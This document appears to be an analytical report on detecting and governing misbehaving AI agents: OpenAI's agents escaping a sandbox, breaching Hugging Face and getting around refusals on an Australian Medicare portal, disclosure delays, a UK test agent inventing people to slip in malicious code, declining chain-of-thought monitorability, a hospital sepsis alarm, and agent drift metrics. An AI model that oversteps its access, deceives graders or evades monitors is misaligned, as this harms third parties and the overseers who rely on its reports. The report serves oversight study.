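OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

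OpenAI is also centralising its incident response. It plans to define which behaviours trigger an escalation, which teams must respond, and who decides on pausing and restarting. Another planned tool would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to the alert. Much of this was still in development when the company published its report in August.

Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

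The replay was a lenient test, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors. It also seems to start timing too late. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached the internet more than three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A separate incident in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

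An alert is useful only if the responders can stop the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, who criticises the company for fixing problems only after they emerge. One of his examples is a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, so the 30-minute rule would not have helped.

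Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. The agents in July wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Newer models may be harder to monitor. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

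OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

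Better behaviour may not make up for weaker monitoring. If a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of its runs and monitors catch a share $d$ of those cases, the share of runs with undetected misbehaviour is $m(1-d)$. In a hypothetical example where $m$ is 1% and $d$ is 95%, that is 5 runs in 10,000. If a newer model misbehaves half as often but monitors catch only 85% of cases, the rate rises to 7.5 runs in 10,000. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to make this comparison for Astra.

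OpenAI's expanded system checks more than the model's written reasoning. According to Business Today, its first layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, and reviewer models examine tool use as well as reasoning. Network records can also show forbidden traffic whatever the model writes, and the internal team noticed forbidden internet access, among other things, in May.

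## Unauthorised access that was recognised or reported months later

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. In August 2026 it found that on 18 June an agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September.

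The direct harm seems to have been small. Neither the company nor the government has found any sign that the agent reached medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". But for twelve weeks the agency couldn't check this for itself, because it didn't know anything had happened.

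### A question about skin medicines

The agent's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, explains that the company uses such questions to train models to find and interpret public information. The model was experimental and not meant for release, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

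The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal, which refused some of its requests, and found a way around the refusals. It read internal files, source code and statistics there, and wrote some files. According to OpenAI, it was still looking for the spending figure.

OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer these questions from published statistics. This is a constraint gap because, whether or not the task stated that requirement, nothing on OpenAI's side enforced it when the agent acted. The agent had live internet access, so only the portal's own defences could stop it. OpenAI has since replaced live access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages. An agent can't break into a website through a stored copy, but it can only consult pages that someone has stored.

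### Three delays

Detection lag has two parts. The first runs from the action to its detection, when a person or a program picks it out. The second runs from detection to understanding, when the people responsible know what happened and that it matters. A third delay can follow, because an organisation may understand what its agent did and still not tell whoever the agent affected. The affected party is in the dark for the sum of all three:

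$$t_{\text{told}} - t_{\text{act}} = (t_{\text{det}} - t_{\text{act}}) + (t_{\text{und}} - t_{\text{det}}) + (t_{\text{told}} - t_{\text{und}}).$$

Better logs and monitoring can shorten the first two delays but not the third, which lasts until somebody decides to send a message. That delay is likely to be longer if nobody is responsible for sending it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates below are Australian.

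| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
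| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

Most reports give a figure of 84 days, counted from 18 June, which was still the date in America when the agent gained access.

### Records that nobody was reading

OpenAI evidently had the records that later exposed the agent from the time they were created, since its search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But it began looking for affected organisations only after the Hugging Face breach, which it linked to its own agents on 20 July. By then the Medicare records had existed for about a month. The search then took at most three weeks or so, which is fairly quick for that volume of material.

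Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of old records with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

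OpenAI might not have started this search without the Hugging Face breach. It says the monitoring it has added since then would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff. That is the company's own assessment, but one later case supports it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the new monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

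### What the portal's operator could see

Services Australia didn't detect the access. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. An operator that can't detect an intrusion depends entirely on the intruder's owner to report it, which makes the third delay far more important.

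The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had clearly returned refusals before the agent got around them. A monitoring system could look for a run of refusals followed by unusual access to internal files. Refusals alone would be a weak signal, since a public website probably turns away automated requests all the time.

Outsiders still can't tell whether Services Australia had no useful record of the access or had one that nobody read. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government released the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings. Having no useful record would be an evidence gap, which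 calls for better logging, while an unread record calls for a person or program to read the logs. The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to move to the government's main open-data site, which is better protected.

The agency was also slow to find OpenAI's email. It arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday, in an inbox for the public to report security weaknesses, and staff found it at 2:12 pm on Friday in what the agency calls a "daily sweep". They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. But the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear until nine days after the email. By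 OpenAI's account, most of those nine days came after an agent was found to have entered a government system. The company can't be blamed for that delay, except for choosing a poor address.

### The month before the email

OpenAI says it spent the month between its discovery and the email "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Smalley and Greig (2026) add in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had wanted to give the government a full account.

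It seems entirely reasonable for a company to spend a few days checking before it sends a notice. A company sifting billions of runs will find many cases that look suspicious but turn out to be harmless, and a false report of a break-in wastes the time of the security team that receives it. In one of OpenAI's first four Australian cases, for example, its agents had collected statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI decided that the case did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

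The Medicare case was less ambiguous, and OpenAI's security team had written it up as an incident by 12 August. It isn't public when the team felt it understood the incident, so outsiders can't tell how much of the following month belongs to the second delay and how much to the third. The email of 10 September still didn't give a full account. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system, but the statement that IT-Online reproduced less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

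An agency will normally replace its credentials at once if it learns they may have leaked, but it has less reason to hurry if it has been reassured. A short notice in mid-August, marked as preliminary, would have let Services Australia check its system and change anything sensitive while OpenAI kept investigating. OpenAI could have corrected the details later, as it eventually did.

The government's early statements had the same problem. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. OpenAI's later statement was less reassuring about two of them. At the Victorian Department of Health, for example, agents had used an exposed access key, and it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. First accounts of an incident are often wrong, so a notice needs follow-ups whether it is sent early or late.

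### Who decided when to write

The public accounts don't name the person who chose the date or the address. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie*, relaying the BBC, reports Kwon's explanation that staff treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That would explain both the choice of inbox and the email's wording. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes the email's opening, which announces "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". The email went on to describe what the model had done, but it opened like the routine reports that researchers send to such inboxes, which are usually about the vulnerability itself, even though the more important fact was that OpenAI's own agent had already used it.

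OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice. This doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach by then. If he didn't, the people who had found it had apparently not reported it to him before the meeting.

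No rule required OpenAI to notify the agency, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In early September OpenAI had said, about a different incident, that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That was a fair description, but a company can give an employee a deadline for reporting without an industry standard. This was an accountability gap because OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the agency on any day of that month, but it has not described anyone as having the duty to do so.

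OpenAI has accepted most of this criticism. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and says that the company should have handled its response better. Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and that OpenAI will now notify an affected party before it fully understands a case and work out the rest with them.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, and Albanese announced that legislation planned for 2027 would make reporting mandatory. The review had only recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the official announcement set no deadlines or penalties. HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to get some protection from penalties. This would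 help, because otherwise a company that searches its old records thoroughly risks more punishment than one that never looks.

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company understands what happened, the company can extend it by continuing to investigate. Starting the deadline at the first alert would send agencies many notices about false alarms. A short notice soon after detection, followed by a fuller report, would limit both problems.

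### When an outside evaluator runs the test

Other laboratories have had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news site BZH Life.

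Anthropic's case took between three and four months from the earliest tests to public disclosure, and Google's took at least three. OpenAI's similar figure of 84 days isn't directly comparable, because it ends with a private email to the affected agency. Anthropic and Google may also have warned the affected organisations long before the public found out. Smalley and Greig note that Anthropic hadn't named the three organisations in its case, which makes it hard for anyone else to ask them when they heard.

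Misconfiguration is a partial defence because it makes an incident weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. In a hacking test, a model told to break into something may mistake a real company for a target if the test network is accidentally open to the internet. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the agent had a question about skin medicines and no reason to attack anyone. Misconfiguration does not excuse a delay in telling the company, whose systems were broken into either way.

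In the Meta and Google cases, an outside evaluator, Irregular, ran the tests. Laboratories hire such firms partly because independent testers are more credible, but this splits control of the test between two organisations. Suppose an evaluator forgets to close a test network's connection to the internet, and the laboratory's model attacks a real business. The laboratory could say that the network should have been closed, and the evaluator could say that the model should have detected that it had left the exercise. Both would be right, but arguing over the cause wouldn't settle who should have been monitoring the test.

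Whoever can see the network and switch it off is best placed to monitor it, which in this example is the evaluator. Only the laboratory can retrain the model or check whether it did the same thing in other tests, so the laboratory needs to hear about the incident quickly. The affected business has no contract with either of them. Unless the laboratory and the evaluator agree in advance who will notify outsiders, each may reasonably assume that the other has done it. They also need to agree who keeps the logs and for how long, because if the evaluator deletes its records when a project ends, the laboratory will have nothing to search if it investigates later.

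Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of interaction records after the Hugging Face breach and found no cases like OpenAI's on Australian government websites. This is much stronger evidence than no search at all, but it covers only what Anthropic recorded and what its search could detect.

### A test contained within an hour

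The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, caught a misbehaving agent much faster. During a test, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

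The institute was monitoring traffic while the test ran, so nobody had to search old records to detect the problem. The alert came from the network rather than from the agent's own account of its work, and the staff who understood it were able to stop the test. In OpenAI's case in June, the records went into storage while the agent carried on.

The comparison slightly favours the institute, because Tor traffic is conspicuous and few ordinary tasks need it. An agent assigned to look up health statistics is expected to send requests to a health statistics website, so a monitor would have had to recognise what was wrong with those particular requests. The institute was also running a test in which it presumably expected trouble, whereas OpenAI had given its agent a routine research question.

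That last difference makes it risky to decide how closely to monitor an agent from the description of its task. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that a low-risk agent that summarises public documents needs less monitoring than one that can move money or reach production systems. Monitoring every agent equally would be wasteful, but the Medicare agent would have seemed low-risk by that description, because its job was to find and interpret public statistics. With live internet access and few safeguards, it could reach far more than the job required. An organisation that bases monitoring on what its agents can reach, rather than on the tasks it gives them, would have monitored this one closely.

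## A hospital committee that switched off a sepsis alarm

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a program that warned staff about sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. The program hadn't changed, but the first wave of COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. Michigan had a committee in charge of clinical AI, and the alerts stopped within a month of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. By contrast, when OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board in June 2026, they let the evaluation continue.

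### What the model calculated

Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, then head of the committee, describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6 for inpatients.

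The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}.$$

The weights came from past patients' data and stayed fixed. If $x_1$ is body temperature, $\beta_1$ reflects how strongly fever was associated with sepsis in that data. COVID-19 then gave many patients a fever for a different reason. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the letter that reported the shutdown, says that this fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

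Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 12 have sepsis. Another 100 patients then arrive with COVID-19 and similar readings. The model flags them too, but only 4 have bacterial sepsis. Alerts double and the share that are correct falls from 12% to 8%, even though the model treats the first 100 patients as before. This is both data drift, because more patients have a fever, and concept drift, because a fever is now weaker evidence of sepsis.

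### More alerts from fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

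| Week, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients, but that explains only part of the change. Adding the missing patients back, and assuming none of them would have set off an alert, gives 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, which is 14% rather than 21%. The remaining increase must have come from new or sicker patients.

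In the first week, the number of alerts fell slightly, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. A hospital that monitored only the number of alerts would have missed this rise.

Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious but give no accuracy figures for those weeks. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Pausing the alerts could still have made sense, because nurses had limited time and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

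### Who could stop it

Nurses noticed the problem, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but "paused", the word used in the study of alert volumes, fits better because Michigan was using the same version for alerts again before it adopted a new one in late 2024. It is unclear when the alerts resumed or who approved the restart. Singh co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent accounts of how well his committee worked.

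The best evidence that the committee had the authority to switch off the sepsis alarm is that it did so. Michigan Medicine's current *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* lets the committee "endorse or defer" new AI tools but mentions no power to switch off one already in use. An endorsement requires a unanimous vote with at least six of nine voting departments present, and the committee normally meets once a month. The rules in 2020 may have been different. If stopping a faulty alarm required a vote like that, it could take weeks. It would be safer to let one person stop a tool immediately and have the committee decide whether to restart it.

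Finlayson and colleagues recommend giving frontline staff and the committee separate duties. Clinicians report changes in their patients or practice, and predictions that conflict with their judgement. The committee monitors the model's performance, makes reporting easy, and tells people what happened to the concerns they reported. Both are necessary because some causes are hard for clinicians to see, such as a routine update to the records software that changes the definition of a variable the model uses.

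### Poor performance before the pandemic

The model was already performing badly when the pandemic began. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

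The two figures are based on different definitions of sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by recognising cases that doctors already suspect. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that each health system has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms.

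At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. Nurses can tell when they are getting too many alerts, but nothing alerts them when the model misses a patient. The misses became known through a study published 14 months after the pause. It is unclear whether the committee had any of these figures in April 2020.

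In the study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about four a week, among roughly 150 flagged hospitalisations a week. Switching it off meant that a few patients might lose a useful warning. That was a reasonable risk if nurses could no longer respond properly to the alerts.

### The model since then

These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have replaced the first version. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

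They tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It beat the old version at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, and 26% at the best site. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, so a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alerts or far too few.

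### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), by the US health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals had checked their models on their own data.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
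| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Only 38% of hospitals outside a larger group monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62% of hospitals in a group. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which covers a study of the previous year's data, reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, probably because building and testing need similar skills. A small hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists may also have nobody to check it.

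The figures probably overstate how much hospitals evaluate their models. The hospitals reported the figures themselves, about half of those invited replied, and a single evaluation after launch counts the same as continuous monitoring. Another 18% didn't know whether they had done any evaluation after launch. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, claims that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. The figures and this claim could both be true, since a hospital can check a model once and never again.

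Two-thirds of the hospitals said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating models, and 74% named more than one responsible party. Several reviewers may catch more faults, or each may leave the work to the others. The question covered only who evaluates the models, so the survey doesn't show how many hospitals have someone with the power to switch a model off, as Michigan did. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking hospitals about AI again this year.

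Ordinary safety reporting may not fill the gap. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing patient-safety systems have difficulty detecting AI risks, because they often depend on clinicians, patients or relatives noticing that something went wrong.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. A manufacturer that changes an approved device generally needs further approval, which discourages frequent improvements. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what performance they must reach. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a later change needs no new submission if it follows the plan and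 the device remains safe and effective.

The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI dates from August 2025 and isn't binding. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI devices in a study covering 2023 to 2025 had no such plan.

Erpenbach proposes that material model updates may reopen an approval. A deployer and a provider could reduce the resulting work by agreeing in advance which updates may go ahead after specified tests and which need a new decision. But such a change plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its product. At Michigan the manufacturer had not changed the product, so the hospital needed monitoring.

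The FDA has moved more slowly on that. Under its January 2025 draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a product's performance once it is on the market. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, such a plan would set out how to detect a change in performance, look for causes such as shifting input data, and correct the problem. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use. Hospitals are left with more of the checking because, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, new frameworks for such measurement are still to come in 2026, while the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves.

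### What carries over to language-model agents

An organisation can name an owner for an AI agent and give someone the power to stop it, much as the hospital did. The purchasing manager could be the purchasing agent's named owner, receive complaints about it, and cut off its access to the ordering system without asking IT. An agent can do damage in minutes, so the manager needs to be able to do this without waiting for a monthly meeting.

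Stopping the purchasing agent takes more preparation than pausing the sepsis alerts did. When Michigan paused the alerts, doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. If the manager stops the agent, somebody has to place the orders by hand and find out which ones it left half finished. People can also come to rely on a tool so much that stopping it is no longer practical. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care. An occasional day without the agent would show whether the staff can still manage without it.

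Monitoring is harder to copy. The sepsis model produces one number per patient, so a hospital can count how many patients exceed the threshold and set a statistical alarm on that count. An agent that reads quotes, writes emails and places orders produces no comparable single number to track.

A hospital can also compare predictions with what happened to the patients, but treatment can distort the comparison. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted outcome. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning looks like a false alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also harm patients and still appear accurate. For instance, doctors might withhold treatment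 because of a bleak forecast, and the patient's death would then seem to confirm it. With the purchasing agent, there may be no outcome to compare, because the company never finds out how the suppliers it rejected would have performed.

The Michigan nurses noticed the change because each alert interrupted them. An agent that places orders on its own may not interrupt anyone, so its owner has to look for mistakes, for example by checking a random sample of orders each week against the quotes the agent received.

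## Measuring drift in agents: the Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes monitoring an agent with the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measurements of the agent's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. An operator could use most of these measurements today. However, Rath's figures on how fast agents drift come from simulated agents and may not hold for deployed ones.

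Rath's paper, published in January 2026, mainly concerns systems in which several agents share a task. It distinguishes three types of drift. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from what the user intended, as when a financial analysis agent gradually writes less about risks and more about opportunities. In coordination drift, agents stop working well together. For example, the agent that hands out tasks may start to favour some of the others and overload them. In behavioural drift, an agent adopts a strategy it didn't use at first, such as storing its working notes in the chat history instead of the memory tool. Rath uses the term "behavioural drift" only for this third type, although all three fit its broader sense.

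### Twelve measurements and one alarm

The index has four groups of three metrics.

| Group | Weight | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of answers to equivalent inputs, steps of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, whether agents keep to their roles |
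| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often a person has to intervene |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1. If $\bar C$, $\bar T$, $\bar I$ and $\bar B$ are the averages of the four groups, in the order of the table, the index is

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar C + 0.25\,\bar T + 0.25\,\bar I + 0.20\,\bar B.$$

Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Requiring three windows prevents one odd batch of work from being counted as drift, but it also delays detection. Rath doesn't say how far apart the windows start. If they don't overlap, detecting drift takes at least 150 interactions, and more than half of the simulated workflows were shorter than that.

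An average can also hide a serious change. If an agent's tool use changes so completely that all three tool metrics fall to 0 while the other nine stay at 1, the index is exactly 0.75. The alarm would not go off, because it requires a score below 0.75. An operator who adopts the index should therefore set a limit for each group of metrics as well as for the total.

Some metrics are hard to obtain. A company with a single purchasing agent has no coordination to measure, so it has to drop a quarter of the index and adjust the other weights. Someone has to establish which answers were right before confidence can be compared with accuracy, and comparing reasoning steps requires access to the reasoning, which a provider may hide. Tool-use metrics are the easiest to start with because the harness already handles every tool call and can log it.

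### Figures from simulated agents

Rath simulated 847 workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Half of the simulated agents that drifted had fallen below an index of 0.85 by their 73rd interaction. This "median onset" uses a looser threshold than the alarm, so it marks when the decline became detectable, not when the alarm would have alerted an operator.

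Rath then compared drifted workflows, those with an index below 0.70, to workflows above 0.85. Task success was 50.6% in the drifted group and 87.3% in the other. The paper's projected 42% fall is the relative difference between these rates; the absolute difference is about 37 percentage points. The drifted group also needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 in the other. The comparison of interventions is partly circular because the index itself counts them, so a workflow with many interventions is more likely to be in the drifted group.

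The simulation also included three remedies: summarising an agent's history at regular intervals, sending work to the more stable agents and resetting the others, and adding examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt. Rath reports a "drift reduction" of 51.9%, 63.0% and 70.4% respectively, and 81.5% for all three together. With no remedy, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions. With all three, it ended at 0.89, so the combination prevented 0.22 of the 0.27 fall. These percentages are based on the index, although Rath's conclusion presents similar figures as a reduction in errors. The distinction matters most for the third remedy, because an agent that keeps seeing examples of its early behaviour will probably resemble its early self, and therefore score well, whether or not its work is any better. The first remedy has a risk that the index doesn't measure, since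 summarising the history caused agents in Chen's experiment to lose their rules.

These numbers all come from simulated agents, not working ones. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and generated the labels that marked answers as right or wrong. Rath's assumptions determine how fast the simulated agents decline, and the paper doesn't give the equations or parameters that set the rate. The small p-values (below 0.001) show that the simulated groups differ from each other, but not that real agents behave like either group.

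Later papers overstate the strength of Rath's study. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) says that the work "demonstrate[s] measurable degradation" in multi-agent systems. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) cites it among recent work that "shows" degradation. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) says that Rath simulated the workflows, but it does so under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" and concludes that the results help confirm degradation as "an empirically observed phenomenon".

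Rath's abstract is clear about the simulation, but in the limitations section Rath writes that "our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and that the longest "observation windows" span 18 months. Someone who read only that section could easily take the paper for a field study.

The misreading matters because Marín and Chaudhary use Rath's median of 73 as one of two pieces of evidence for their claim that an agent without adaptive controls will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations of its first breakdown. The other is a laboratory exercise in which people spent two weeks trying to make live agents fail and documented eleven cases. Those failures were real, but an agent that fails under attack won't necessarily deteriorate in ordinary use.

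### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the choice of baseline

A smaller calculation shows more clearly what a drift measure can do. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of proportions has moved from another. Rath applies it to the settings that agents pass to their tools, and Marín and Chaudhary apply it to the mix of tool calls. If $q_i$ is the baseline share of calls of type $i$ and $p_i$ the current share, the divergence is

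$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and increases as they differ more. Natural logarithms give a value in nats. Marín and Chaudhary use base-2 logarithms, which give bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

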